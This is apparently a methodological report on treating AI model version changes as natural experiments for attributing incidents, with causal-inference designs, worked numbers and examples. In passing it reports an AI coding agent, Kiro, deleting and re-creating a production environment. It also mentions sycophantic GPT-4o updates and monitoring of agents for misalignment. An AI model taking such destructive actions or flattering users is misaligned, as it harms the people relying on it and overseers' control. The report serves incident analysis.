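# Model version changes as natural experiments for attributing AI incidents

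## What a model version is and what surrounds it in a deployed system

A company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. One week the supplier updates the AI model behind it, and complaints about the chatbot double. The website, staff and customers are the same as the week before, and nobody knows of anything else that changed. Most people would suspect the new model, and the timing is evidence for that. Updates like this happen often, so they might help show whether the model or something around it was at fault, which is rarely clear from a single failure.

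In this report, an AI incident is an event in which the behaviour of a deployed AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Official definitions are often narrower. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's definition, which includes only events that led to harm and classes those that could plausibly have done so as "AI hazards". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near harms. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" excludes them and requires something on the order of a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. By the EU standard, the support chatbot probably had no incidents in either week. A wide definition gives a comparison more events but groups trivial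 ones with grave ones.

### The layers of a deployed system

A chatbot is made up of several components, which different parties can alter. The central component is the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training and used to predict what comes next in a text. A model version is one particular set of weights. The surrounding components belong partly to the developer and partly to the deployer, the organisation that puts the model into use (sometimes the same company).

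| Layer | What it contains | Who can change it | What an outsider sees of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Often a new model name, sometimes nothing |
| Serving stack | Hardware, compilers, load balancers and sampling code that run the weights | Whoever hosts the model | Usually nothing |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the user's messages | Developer and deployer | Nothing, unless they publish it |
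| Harness | Software that manages context, memory, tools and settings | Developer and deployer, sometimes users | Release notes, at best |
| Safeguards and policies | Filters, monitoring, age limits, rules of use | Developer and deployer | The written rules, rarely the filters |
| Deploying organisation | Staff, permissions, review and escalation procedures | The deployer | Very little before an incident |
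| Users | Who uses the system, and for what | The users | Very little; the deployer's logs show it |

The sampling code in the serving stack usually picks each next word partly by chance, so the same weights can answer the same question well one time and badly the next, and a change to that code can shift the odds for every user. In *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for customers who build on the Claude models, Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model name. It also warns that request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change even when the weights don't, and that an infrastructure update is the most likely explanation when a stable model starts behaving differently.

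For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. The models' names stayed the same, and OpenAI mentioned no change to the weights. A deployer counting misread receipts could have seen the count drop that day and not known why without reading the changelog.

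A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour as sharply as new weights can. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an episode from May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt. The paper also describes a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's order history before giving advice. When a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, the agent falls back on generic advice. The chatbot then seems worse to the customer, although the weights are not the cause.

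Changes to harness settings can be just as easy to miss. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, can choose the model, its level of effort, and the point at which the tool condenses a long session to make room. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI changed the default for condensing in its service for building agents, so that it now runs in the background unless the deployer turns this off. Some changes come with a new model, so a deployer who switches gets both at once. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told customers moving to it that a new safeguard, automated monitoring, would check agents' work for signs of misalignment and could stop a conversation for review.

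The organisation and its users leave the least public record. Sidhu and colleagues want monitoring to preserve both technical logs and organisational context, including design changes after deployment, oversight structures and how staff approve or escalate decisions. The deployer holds most of this information, so an outside investigator has to ask for it.

### Snapshots, aliases and product names

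People outside the provider can't see a model's weights, so they track versions by name, but the same name can refer to different versions over time. A snapshot is a name, traditionally containing a date, that is meant to always refer to the same version. An alias is a name that the provider may later point to a newer version. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. In 2025 Anthropic told customers that its aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended using the full snapshot name in production.

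With the next generation, Anthropic dropped the dates from its model names. The company says that `claude-sonnet-4-6` identifies a fixed snapshot, that any update gets a new name, and that it is a common misconception to read the name as a moving pointer. An investigator who finds `claude-sonnet-4-6` in a log therefore knows which weights produced the output, but cannot be certain with `claude-sonnet-4-5`, because that name is a pointer that can move.

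OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` points to the model used in ChatGPT, and according to the OpenAI changelog it switched to a different model on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A deployer who used the alias throughout that period got four model changes without editing any code. A new name also doesn't always mean a new model. For example, the "Healthcare" configurations that OpenAI released on 24 November pair existing models with a harness for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources.

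Product names identify the model version even less precisely. Attributing an output to "ChatGPT" identifies a product and a date at most. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, all under that name. The company had not proactively announced the latest one, because it expected the change to be subtle. It also updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 without changing the name (OpenAI, 2026). A product may also contain a router, which decides which model answers each request, so two customers who type the same question in the same minute can get answers from different models.

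Model versions differ because of their training, which runs in stages. The first and most expensive is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns from good responses written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can include correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and how much each one counts shape the model's behavior.

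The GPT-4o updates changed only the stages after pre-training. Each update combined many small adjustments that OpenAI had often tested separately, so even a perfect comparison of two versions would not show which adjustment caused the harm.

### Defective models or careless deployment

People who study AI incidents disagree about which layers matter most. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the two sides neutral names. "Upstream" safety concerns the model apart from any particular application, and "downstream" safety concerns the system in its context of use.

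A service interruption at Amazon in December 2025 was blamed both on an AI agent and on the access controls around it. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, engineers had let the company's AI coding agent Kiro make changes, and the agent chose to delete and re-create the environment. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* countered that a person could have made the error, but an AI agent did. If the Financial Times account is correct, both explanations are partly right, because the interruption required both the over-broad permission and the agent's action.

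*AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, is the best-known statement of the downstream view. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the web page it links to. The model has no access to that page, so no amount of work on the model will make it refuse only the malicious requests. They apply this argument mainly to misuse and think it is weaker for accidents. They agree that studying the model makes sense when people rely on its wrong answers about law or medicine.

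The opposing view, that safety is a property of the model, is by their account so widespread that hardly anyone states it. Companies act on it when they test models for dangerous behaviour before release, and policymakers do so when they set thresholds by the amount of computing used in training. The view is attractive because one set of weights may serve thousands of deployers, so a flaw in it can appear in all their products at once. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that some interventions belong at the model level and others in the system or its context, and that blanket statements either way do not help. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the harm comes from the model and how much from the system or its context.

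Several writers have tried to answer that by sorting incidents. *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) attributes most failures to data pipelines, infrastructure and operations, and refers to post-incident analyses across the industry without naming one. ISACA's *Avoiding AI Pitfalls in 2026*, a blog post from a professional body for IT auditors, calls the biggest failures of 2025 organisational, based on a handful of chosen examples.

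Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. They assigned 779 (59%) to failures of deployment and governance, 297 to misuse, 196 (15%) to the model or other technical faults, and 59 to the handling of private data. They make no causal claims, and they treat the failure codes as provisional because their coders agreed only moderately. The counts also depend on the coding rule, which gave each incident a single code for the failure closest to the harm. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and they coded this as a violation of contextual norms rather than a model defect. That may be right, but a different model in the same app might have declined those conversations, and the coding does not test that possibility.

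Who gets blamed for an incident depends partly on how its causes are categorized. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, traced 83% of workplace incidents to systems with traits that workers did not want, such as being imaginative where the job called for practical. They attributed 74% of the mismatches to developers, based on a survey of the traits that 197 developers would prefer for such tasks. Those developers had not built the systems in the incidents. "Design" also covers several layers of a deployed system, since an over-imaginative legal assistant could make things up because of its weights, its sampling settings or its prompt.

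Reading more incident reports is unlikely to show which part of a system failed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) attributes invented legal citations to a missing safeguard, outdated regulatory information to a fault in the index the model searched, and a quiet shift after a provider's update to drift in the model. To the user, all three are wrong answers. Press coverage seldom tells them apart, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites several critics who say media reports generally lack the technical detail needed to explain what failed. Classifications built on those reports do not supply that detail. The tracker described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) sorts incidents by severity, legal risk level, cause and two levels of subject, but not by model version.

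### Version changes as natural experiments

Model updates offer another kind of evidence because they change one layer while the others may stay the same. When a new model version replaces an old one and no other layer changes, the proposal is to measure the effect of the new weights as the difference between the incident rate after the update and the rate the old version would have produced over the same period.

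Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because it divides cases much as an experiment would, although they did not assign the change themselves. The support chatbot's supplier chose the update's date for its own reasons, and the customers who wrote in before and after it had no say in which version answered them. Nobody observes the rate the old version would have produced after the update, so an investigator has to estimate it, and most of the technical work goes into making that estimate credible. The result only compares the two versions, so a flaw they share will not change the rate, however much harm it does.

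This method has no single founding author or paper. It draws on causal inference, company post-mortems, audits and regulators' files. In a related paper, *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), Tribbia, who works at Google, examines how model quality affects how much people use a product, rather than how often it harms them. Because launches usually coincide with marketing campaigns, press coverage and seasonal changes in demand, Tribbia compares users of a single version whose different mixes of tasks give them better or worse results from the same model. In tests on synthetic data with a known effect, the technique recovered 81 to 88 percent of that effect.

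Anyone who wants to know what a version change did cannot use that approach, but the same warning applies. A confound is anything else that changed along with the model and could explain the shift. If the support chatbot's update coincided with an advertising campaign that doubled the number of customers writing in, complaints could have doubled even if the new weights had no effect.

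## How a before-and-after comparison can identify a cause

Dividing complaints by sessions corrects for an advertising campaign that only brings in more customers, but not for one that brings in a different kind of customer, such as first-time buyers who don't understand the returns policy. These buyers would have complained more under the old version too, and the investigator needs to know how much more.

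Statisticians write this problem down in terms of potential outcomes. In the weeks after an update, each deployment has two possible incident rates: Y(1) if it runs the new version and Y(0) if it runs the old one. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a review of methods that economists use for such problems, define the target as the average effect on the units that received the change. For model updates, that is

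τ = E[Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) | switched]

where E means an average, the subscript 2 marks the period after the switch, and the bar restricts the average to deployments that switched. Y₂(0) is the rate that nobody observes, and the standard designs differ mainly in how they estimate it.

The definition assumes that a deployment's rate depends only on its own version. Suppose the new model frustrates some customers so much that they move to a rival shop, whose chatbot still runs the old version, and complain there. The rival's rate then no longer shows what the old version's rate would be if no shop had switched. The definition also does not specify why the rate changed. If the deployer rewrites the system prompt on the day of the switch, τ for that day includes the effects of both changes, and none of the designs based on dates can separate them.

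### Comparing a deployment with its own past

The simplest estimate is the average rate after the switch minus the average rate before it, Ȳ₂ − Ȳ₁. Treating this difference as the effect of the new version assumes that the rate would otherwise have stayed the same. That is often false for model updates, because use grows, tasks change, and a much-publicised launch prompts people to look for faults. The timing of the switch can also bias the estimate. A deployer that replaces its model after an unusually bad month will probably see fewer incidents the next month whatever it installs, because the high count was partly due to chance.

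An interrupted time series replaces the assumption of a flat rate with one of a steady trend. The investigator fits a line to the rates before the switch, extends it past the switch, and measures how far the later rates depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give a model for this, which reads as follows in its corrected form:

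Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

T is the time since the start of the series, T₀ is the date of the switch, and Xₜ is 0 before the switch and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the old trend, β₂ the jump at the switch, and β₃ the change in slope. The equation as first published had T instead of T − T₀ in the last term, which made β₂ the gap between the two trend lines at the start of the series rather than at the switch. Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected this in 2020. For counts of incidents, an investigator would normally model the logarithm of the expected count and include exposure, so that exponentiating β₂ gives a rate ratio.

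Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data cover 59 months, each with 600 to 1,100 hospital admissions for acute coronary events, and the estimated fall in admissions is 11%. AI deployers rarely have this much data. A deployer that used OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias between June and November 2026 had only six to nine weeks of data per model. A trend fitted to six weekly counts, several of which may be zero, is close to a guess.

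Even with a long series, other events at the time of the switch could explain a change in the outcome. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list threats that include simultaneous interventions and changes in how people record the outcome. They also advise deciding in advance whether to expect a jump, a change of slope or a delayed effect, because an analyst who picks the shape after looking at the data is more likely to mistake random noise for an effect.

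Regression discontinuity in time uses a narrower window. It compares the expected rate immediately after the switch with the rate immediately before it:

τ at T₀ = (limit of E[Yₜ] as t approaches T₀ from above) − (limit from below)

Customers the day after a version change are much like customers the day before, so slow changes in use can't explain an overnight jump in the incident rate. The comparison works only if everything else that affects incidents changes smoothly across that date. The launch-day publicity that Tribbia warns about would violate this assumption.

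The date of a change may also be unclear. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examines a writing feature that the platform tested on some users for about six months before launching it fully. The researchers used the start of testing as their threshold, partly because they didn't know how the tested feature differed from the launched one. Comparing the period before testing with the period after launch would have left a six-month gap, which defeats the purpose of a narrow window.

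When incidents are rare, a narrow window may contain too few for a reliable comparison. A chatbot with 10,000 sessions a day and 8 incidents per 100,000 sessions has fewer than one incident a day, so the week before the switch would contain about six. A wider window would contain more, but it would also give slow changes unrelated to the switch more time to affect the comparison.

### Comparing deployments that switched with those that stayed

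A better source for the missing rate is a group of deployers that kept the old version over the same weeks. Difference-in-differences subtracts their change from the change among those that switched:

τ̂ = (Ȳ₂ − Ȳ₁ among switchers) − (Ȳ₂ − Ȳ₁ among stayers)

In this hypothetical example, a group of shops all use the same model for their chatbots until some of the shops update. The figures are incidents per 100,000 sessions.

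| Group | Before | After | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the new version | 8 | 20 | +12 | 2.5 |
| Stayed on the old version | 9 | 12 | +3 | 1.33 |

At the shops that switched to the new version, the rate rose from 8 to 20 incidents per 100,000 sessions, an increase of 12, or a factor of 2.5. The rate also rose by 3 at the shops that stayed on the old version, and the new version cannot have caused that. If the switchers' rate would also have risen by 3 without the update, it would have reached 11, and the new version accounts for the remaining 9 extra incidents per 100,000 sessions. If their rate would instead have risen by the same factor as the other shops' rate, 1.33, the new version multiplied it by 2.5 / 1.33, or about 1.9.

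This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the update, the average rate in both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels, as they do here, but the assumption fails if their rates would have changed by different amounts anyway, for example because shops switched when their complaints were already climbing. Roth and colleagues add an assumption that people often leave unstated, that the change has no effect before it happens. A deployer told in March that its model will change in April may tighten its refund rules early, which lowers the "before" rate and makes the update look worse than it is.

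The two answers in the example, 9 extra incidents and a ratio of 1.9, rest on slightly different assumptions. The first assumes that without the switch, the switchers' rate would have risen by 3, as the stayers' did, to 11. The second assumes it would have risen by the same proportion as the stayers', to 10.7. The difference is small because the groups started at nearly the same level. If the stayers had gone from 27 to 36, the ratio would still be 1.9, but subtracting their increase of 9 would leave only 3 extra incidents. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that the assumption of parallel trends holds on every such scale essentially only if the switch was as good as random, the distribution of outcomes without it was stable over time, or the population is a mixture of those two cases. Otherwise the investigator has to justify using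 the difference or the ratio. A busy season probably multiplies incidents more often than it adds a fixed number to everyone's rate, which would favour the ratio, though that depends on the incident.

#### Deployers that switch on different dates

Deployers seldom switch on the same day, so there are several comparisons instead of one. However, the usual regression for such data uses some deployers that switched early as the comparison group for those that switched late. Roth and colleagues explain how this can reverse the sign of the result.

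Suppose the new version adds 2 incidents per 100,000 sessions in a deployer's first month and 10 by its fourth, as users give it riskier tasks. Deployer A switches in March and deployer B in June. Between March and June, the added incidents per 100,000 sessions rise from 2 to 10 at A and from 0 to 2 at B. Subtracting A's increase of 8 from B's increase of 2 gives −6, so the new version appears to prevent incidents even though it caused them at both deployers.

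Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, developed a way round this, which estimates a separate effect for each group of deployers and each period:

ATT(g, t) = (change from g − 1 to t among deployers that switched at g) − (same change among deployers that had not switched by t)

The investigator then averages these effects using weights they choose. In the example, B can serve as a comparison for A until June, but A never serves as one for B. The drawback is that the comparison group shrinks as more deployers switch, and it is empty once the provider retires the old version.

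The investigator also has to count the units correctly. If a supplier updates the model for one large customer but not another, the investigator may have millions of sessions but only two deployers, and anything peculiar to one of them looks like an effect of the model. Roth and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty at the level at which the change was independently assigned, here the deployer. They also warn that the standard methods can perform poorly when few such units switched.

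#### Building a comparison from several deployers

Sometimes one deployer switches and no other resembles it. Synthetic control builds a stand-in from a weighted mixture of others, for example 60% of a furniture shop and 40% of an airline, with weights chosen so that the mixture's incident rate tracked the deployer's before the switch:

Ŷ₂(0) = w₁Y₁,₂ + w₂Y₂,₂ + … + wₙYₙ,₂

Here Yⱼ,₂ is donor j's rate after the switch. The weights are usually positive and add up to one. The key assumption is that a mixture that matched the deployer before the switch would have kept matching it without the switch.

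freeCodeCamp, a teaching site for programmers, recommends this method for upgrades that reach every user at once. That needs some care. If every deployment of the old model switches together, the donors must run other models, and those may have updates of their own. According to the Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool*, the change must not affect the donors, and the treated unit must lie within the range that mixtures of donors can reach. A chatbot with more incidents than any donor fails that condition, because no average of lower rates equals a higher one. The textbook chapter *Synthetic Control* adds that the method needs a long period before the change and many donors.

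I would expect incident data to meet these conditions rarely.

### Taking the new version away again

An update that a provider later reverses gives a second chance to see the effect. If the rate rises when the new version arrives and falls when the old one returns, a confound would have to come and go on the same dates. With one period under the new version between two under the old one, the estimate is

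τ̂ = Ȳ(new) − ½[Ȳ(old, first period) + Ȳ(old, second period)]

When the periods are equally long, this also cancels out a steady upward or downward trend.

A US export control directive created an unusually clean case on 12 June 2026, when it cut off every customer's access to Claude Fable 5 three days after the model's release. Access returned 19 days later. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days and compared them with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was whether a proposed code change, called a pull request, entered the project within seven days. Hua's model was

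Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0ᵢₜ + β₁P1ᵢₜ + β₃P3ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where αᵢ absorbs fixed differences between developers and γₜ absorbs whatever affected everyone on a given day. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 group's work before the release, during the first three days and after access returned, each measured against the suspension. The last term is random error. The effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₃.

That effect was an increase of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua points out that a confound could explain away the result only if it affected just Fable 5 users, started on 12 June and ended on 1 July. The government also chose the dates without regard to how well the developers were doing, so the comparison isn't biased by developers switching models after a bad month.

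The study's design was strong, but its outcome measure could not vary much. Before the release, 93% of the Fable 5 group's pull requests entered the project within a week, and in a sample from both groups, developers approved nearly all of their own. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether Fable 5 caused more or fewer incidents. It also measures the overall effect of losing a model, including any change in speed or usage limits.

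Use of Fable 5 also did not fully recover after the suspension. It appeared in 82% of the group's labelled pull requests before the suspension, under 1% during it, and 27% after access returned. The two periods with access lasted three days and two weeks, so a steady trend would not have cancelled out. Hua checked for this by adding a trend to the statistical model, which changed the estimate from 1.4 points to 1.6.

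Reversals have their own problems when a version's effects outlast it. *Model-Twin Randomization (MoTR) for Estimating the Recurring Individual Treatment Effect* (2022), which deals with one person moving between treatments, lists carryover and slow onset or decay among the complications. A coding agent might leave a bug that surfaces only after the rollback and would be wrongly blamed on the old version. Users who caught the new chatbot giving false answers may also keep checking its answers for weeks, which would prevent some incidents under the old version. And most companies roll back because incidents rose, so part of the fall afterwards may be the return to normal that follows a bad spell.

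### How many incidents a comparison needs

Suppose the support chatbot had 5 incidents in the month before an update and 12 in the month after, over the same number of sessions. If the two versions are equally risky, each of the 17 incidents was as likely to fall in one month as in the other. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is then about 0.14. This is the two-sided p-value, and most researchers would not treat it as much evidence of a difference. With 15 incidents after the update instead of 12, the p-value falls to about 0.04, just under the customary 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

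A p-value of 0.14 also does not rule out the new version as a cause. The 95% interval for the rate ratio in the 5-to-12 case runs from about 0.8 to 8.7, so the data are consistent with both a slight improvement and an eightfold increase in risk. If an update doubled the expected number of incidents from 5 to 10, a test like this would detect the change only about one time in five.

A power calculation, done before looking at the data, gives the number of incidents a comparison needs. The table shows the approximate requirements for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, assuming equal exposure under both versions and a rate of 8 incidents per 100,000 sessions under the old one.

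| True rate ratio | Expected incidents, old version | Expected incidents, new version | Sessions under each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 23 | 46 | 290,000 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 116 | 970,000 |
| 1.2 | 430 | 517 | 5.4 million |

These numbers are for a simple before-and-after comparison in which incidents occur independently. Real incidents cluster, because one broken tool can produce five complaints in an afternoon. Lopez Bernal and colleagues call the extra variation over-dispersion and correct the standard errors for it. If the variance of the counts is twice what it would be for independent incidents, the rise from 5 to 15 has a p-value above 0.1.

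A comparison group removes bias but adds noise, because the investigator now has four uncertain rates instead of two. In the shops example, if each group had 100,000 sessions in each period, the rates in the table are also the counts. For the switchers alone, comparing 8 incidents with 20 gives a p-value of about 0.04. The better estimate, which uses both groups, is the ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 6.2. From the same data, an investigator could honestly report the first result as significant and the second as inconclusive. Narrowing the interval to between 1.3 and 2.7 would take about a million sessions per group in each period.

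Few deployers will ever have enough deaths or other grave harms for this comparison on their own. They can pool data with others or count milder incidents that they can show have the same cause. Even a precise ratio is an average over many sessions, so it can't identify which of the 20 incidents the new version caused.

### Placebo dates, unaffected outcomes and doses

Nobody can observe whether parallel trends would have held after the switch, but an investigator can check the assumption indirectly. The easiest way is to repeat the calculation at a placebo date, when nothing relevant changed. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, used the dates of vendor launches that did not alter the interviewing agent they studied. If the calculation also gives 9 extra incidents at a placebo date, the 9 extra incidents at the real switch are very weak evidence that the switch caused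 them.

With enough history, an investigator can run the same calculation at many placebo dates and see where the actual update date ranks. If the update date shows the largest increase among 20 comparable dates, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in 20. The dates have to be comparable, so a quiet week in February is a poor placebo for an update during the Christmas rush.

Hua's placebo test compared the period before Fable 5's release with the suspension, because nobody in the study had access to the model in either period. The difference was −2.6 percentage points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1 that includes zero, so the check did not fail. But the difference was larger in size than the 1.4 points attributed to access, even though access was the same in both periods. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions from the 1.4-point estimate.

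Roth and colleagues point out that tests on earlier periods often have too little power to detect a divergence that matters. One alternative they describe is to assume that, apart from any effect of the switch, the groups diverged no more after it than they ever did before. If the largest earlier divergence between the shops was 4 incidents per 100,000 sessions, the estimate of 9 becomes a range from 5 to 13, before allowing for chance. A reader can then judge how much hidden divergence it would take to reduce the effect to zero.

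Another check uses an outcome that the model cannot plausibly affect but other changes would. For the support chatbot, that could be complaints about damaged parcels. If those double in the same week, a rush of new customers or a more prominent complaints button is a more likely explanation than the model. Complaints about late parcels would work less well, because a chatbot that promises impossible delivery dates will cause more of them.

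If a new model version causes incidents, the increase should also be larger where the version is used more. *Assessing the impact of prescribed medicines on health outcomes*, a review of population studies, considers trend analyses strongest when they show a dose-response relationship between groups that used a medicine to different degrees. For a model version, the dose is the share of sessions it handles. If it adds 9 incidents per 100,000 sessions in shops that send it everything, it should add about 4.5 in shops that send it half of a similar mix of sessions. It could add more in a shop that sends it only the hard half, so the dose is informative only if the sessions are alike. An equal increase at every dose, including zero, would point to a cause other than the model.

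### Using uneven quality instead of launch dates

All of these checks require deployments or periods to compare. Tribbia's paper on user engagement starts with the case where a provider gives everyone the new version at once, which leaves no unexposed group for difference-in-differences. A provider could keep some users on the old version, but Tribbia says many companies are unwilling to pay to run two versions and to withhold a better product from customers.

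Tribbia's alternative, comparing users of one version who do different tasks, starts by calculating the quality each user experiences:

Qᵢₜ = Σ wᵢ꜀ × q꜀,ᵥ

Here wᵢ꜀ is the share of user i's work that falls in task category c, and q꜀,ᵥ is the rated quality of version v in that category. The shares come from an early period, seven weeks in the main analysis, and stay fixed afterwards. Otherwise, users who moved towards whatever the new model did well would blur cause and effect. The next step subtracts the average for all users of that version:

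Qᵢₜ(centred) = Qᵢₜ − Q̄ᵥ

In Tribbia's simulated data, one version scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. If these are the only two tasks, someone who spends 80% of their time coding gets an average quality of 4.28, and someone who spends 80% writing gets 3.90. If the average user's score is halfway between these, the two users' centred scores are +0.19 and −0.19. A regression then relates the centred scores to how often people use the product, controlling for the version, the week, subscription type and each user's earlier engagement. This removes any effect that a launch has on all users equally.

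The method was tested only on synthetic data, covering 100,000 users, 26 weeks and three versions. For the main outcome, the number of days a user was active, it recovered 87% of the true effect. This fell to 63% without the version controls, and to 62% with current instead of fixed task shares. Shuffling quality scores between users made the effect disappear, as it should. But the method overestimated the effect on users leaving by 36%, and a correction for measurement error that fixed the main estimate made the one for session length worse.

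These tests show that the estimator can work when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for real users. The main assumption is that, after the controls, nothing else about people's choice of tasks affects the outcome. That might be roughly true for engagement, but it is much harder to believe for incidents, because tasks differ in how much damage a mistake can do. A coding agent's mistake may delete a customer's database, while a similar mistake in a short story only produces a bad paragraph. Programmers would then have more serious incidents than novelists even if the model worked equally well for both.

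Another limitation is that the method estimates the effect of an extra point of quality, which is usually not what an incident investigator wants to know. The subtraction removes any change that is the same across all tasks, so the centred scores would not move if a new version became equally worse at everything. An investigator could still use the idea for a narrower purpose. If tests show that an update made the chatbot worse at refunds but not at order tracking, complaints should rise mainly among customers asking about refunds, and there is no obvious reason why a launch-week advertising campaign would produce that pattern.

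## Rollouts, rollbacks, retirements and routing

Which of these designs an investigator can use depends on how the provider or deployer moved traffic between versions, especially on who moved and why.

| How traffic moves | Who moves, and by what rule | Timing | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised A/B test | Users or sessions picked at random | Both versions run side by side | Direct comparison of the two groups |
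| Staged rollout | One plan, region or platform before another | Hours to months apart | Difference-in-differences |
| Full rollout | Everyone | Usually a few days | Before and after, or synthetic control |
| Emergency rollback | Everyone on the new version | Usually hours | Reversal, biased if a bad spell prompted it |
| Forced retirement | Whoever still uses the old version | An announced date | Holdouts before and after, against any exempt users |
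| Deployer's own migration | Deployers that decide to move | Any date before retirement | Staggered difference-in-differences |
| Router | Requests with certain content, or users over a limit | Message by message | Before and after a change in the routing rule |
| Routing fault | Requests that a bug diverts | Often abrupt | Close to random, if the bug ignores content |

### Random tests and staged rollouts

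An A/B test gives the cleanest comparison, because the two groups differ only by chance and use the product over the same days. Companies rarely publish incident rates from these tests. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, experiments and user feedback showed that ChatGPT users tended to prefer an August 2024 GPT-4o update, but this is a finding about user preference, not incident rates.

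The other difficulty is the number of sessions a random test needs. Detecting a doubling from 8 incidents per 100,000 sessions requires 290,000 sessions on the new version. A deployer with 10,000 sessions a day that tries the new version on 1% of them would need almost eight years to reach that number. A provider with 100 million sessions a day would need about seven hours at the same percentage, so a random test of rare harms is realistic mainly for the largest companies.

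Staged rollouts are easier for outsiders to use because providers announce the stages, but each rollout often changes several things at once. GPT-6 began reaching ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans on 7 October 2026 and the Free and Go plans a day later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The first group got GPT-6 Sol and the second got GPT-6 Luna, both with a new interface that mixes text with interactive elements. A difference-in-differences comparison of the two groups would have had one day of data and would have measured the combined effect of Sol and the interface.

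A longer gap opens when a provider leaves the new version off by default for some customers. GPT-5.3 Instant became the standard model for consumers in 2026, but TechInformed reported that it stayed off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces until an administrator enabled it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same way for Enterprise customers, according to 9to5Mac. Administrators who enable a model early may differ from those who wait, so it is safer to compare workspaces by their default than by the version they chose. The investigator then scales the result up, because the default moves only some of the traffic:

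effect of the new version = (difference in the change in incident rates) ÷ (difference in the share of sessions that moved)

Suppose a new version is on by default for one group of users but not for another, and 75% of sessions in the first group move to it, against 15% in the second. If the incident rate rises by 3 per 100,000 sessions more in the first group, dividing by the 0.6 difference in adoption gives an estimated effect of 5 extra incidents per 100,000 sessions that moved. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It assumes that the default affects incidents only through the version people use, and that incident rates in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the new default. The second assumption is doubtful if one group is consumers and the other is offices, because they use chatbots for different things.

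Some users may stay on the old model even after a full rollout. When GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, paid users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Those who kept it had a reason to, such as work that depended on how it behaved, so they do not represent other users well. Plus and Pro users on the web also got stronger personalisation before users on other plans, which makes comparisons between plans harder to interpret.

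### Rollbacks and retirements

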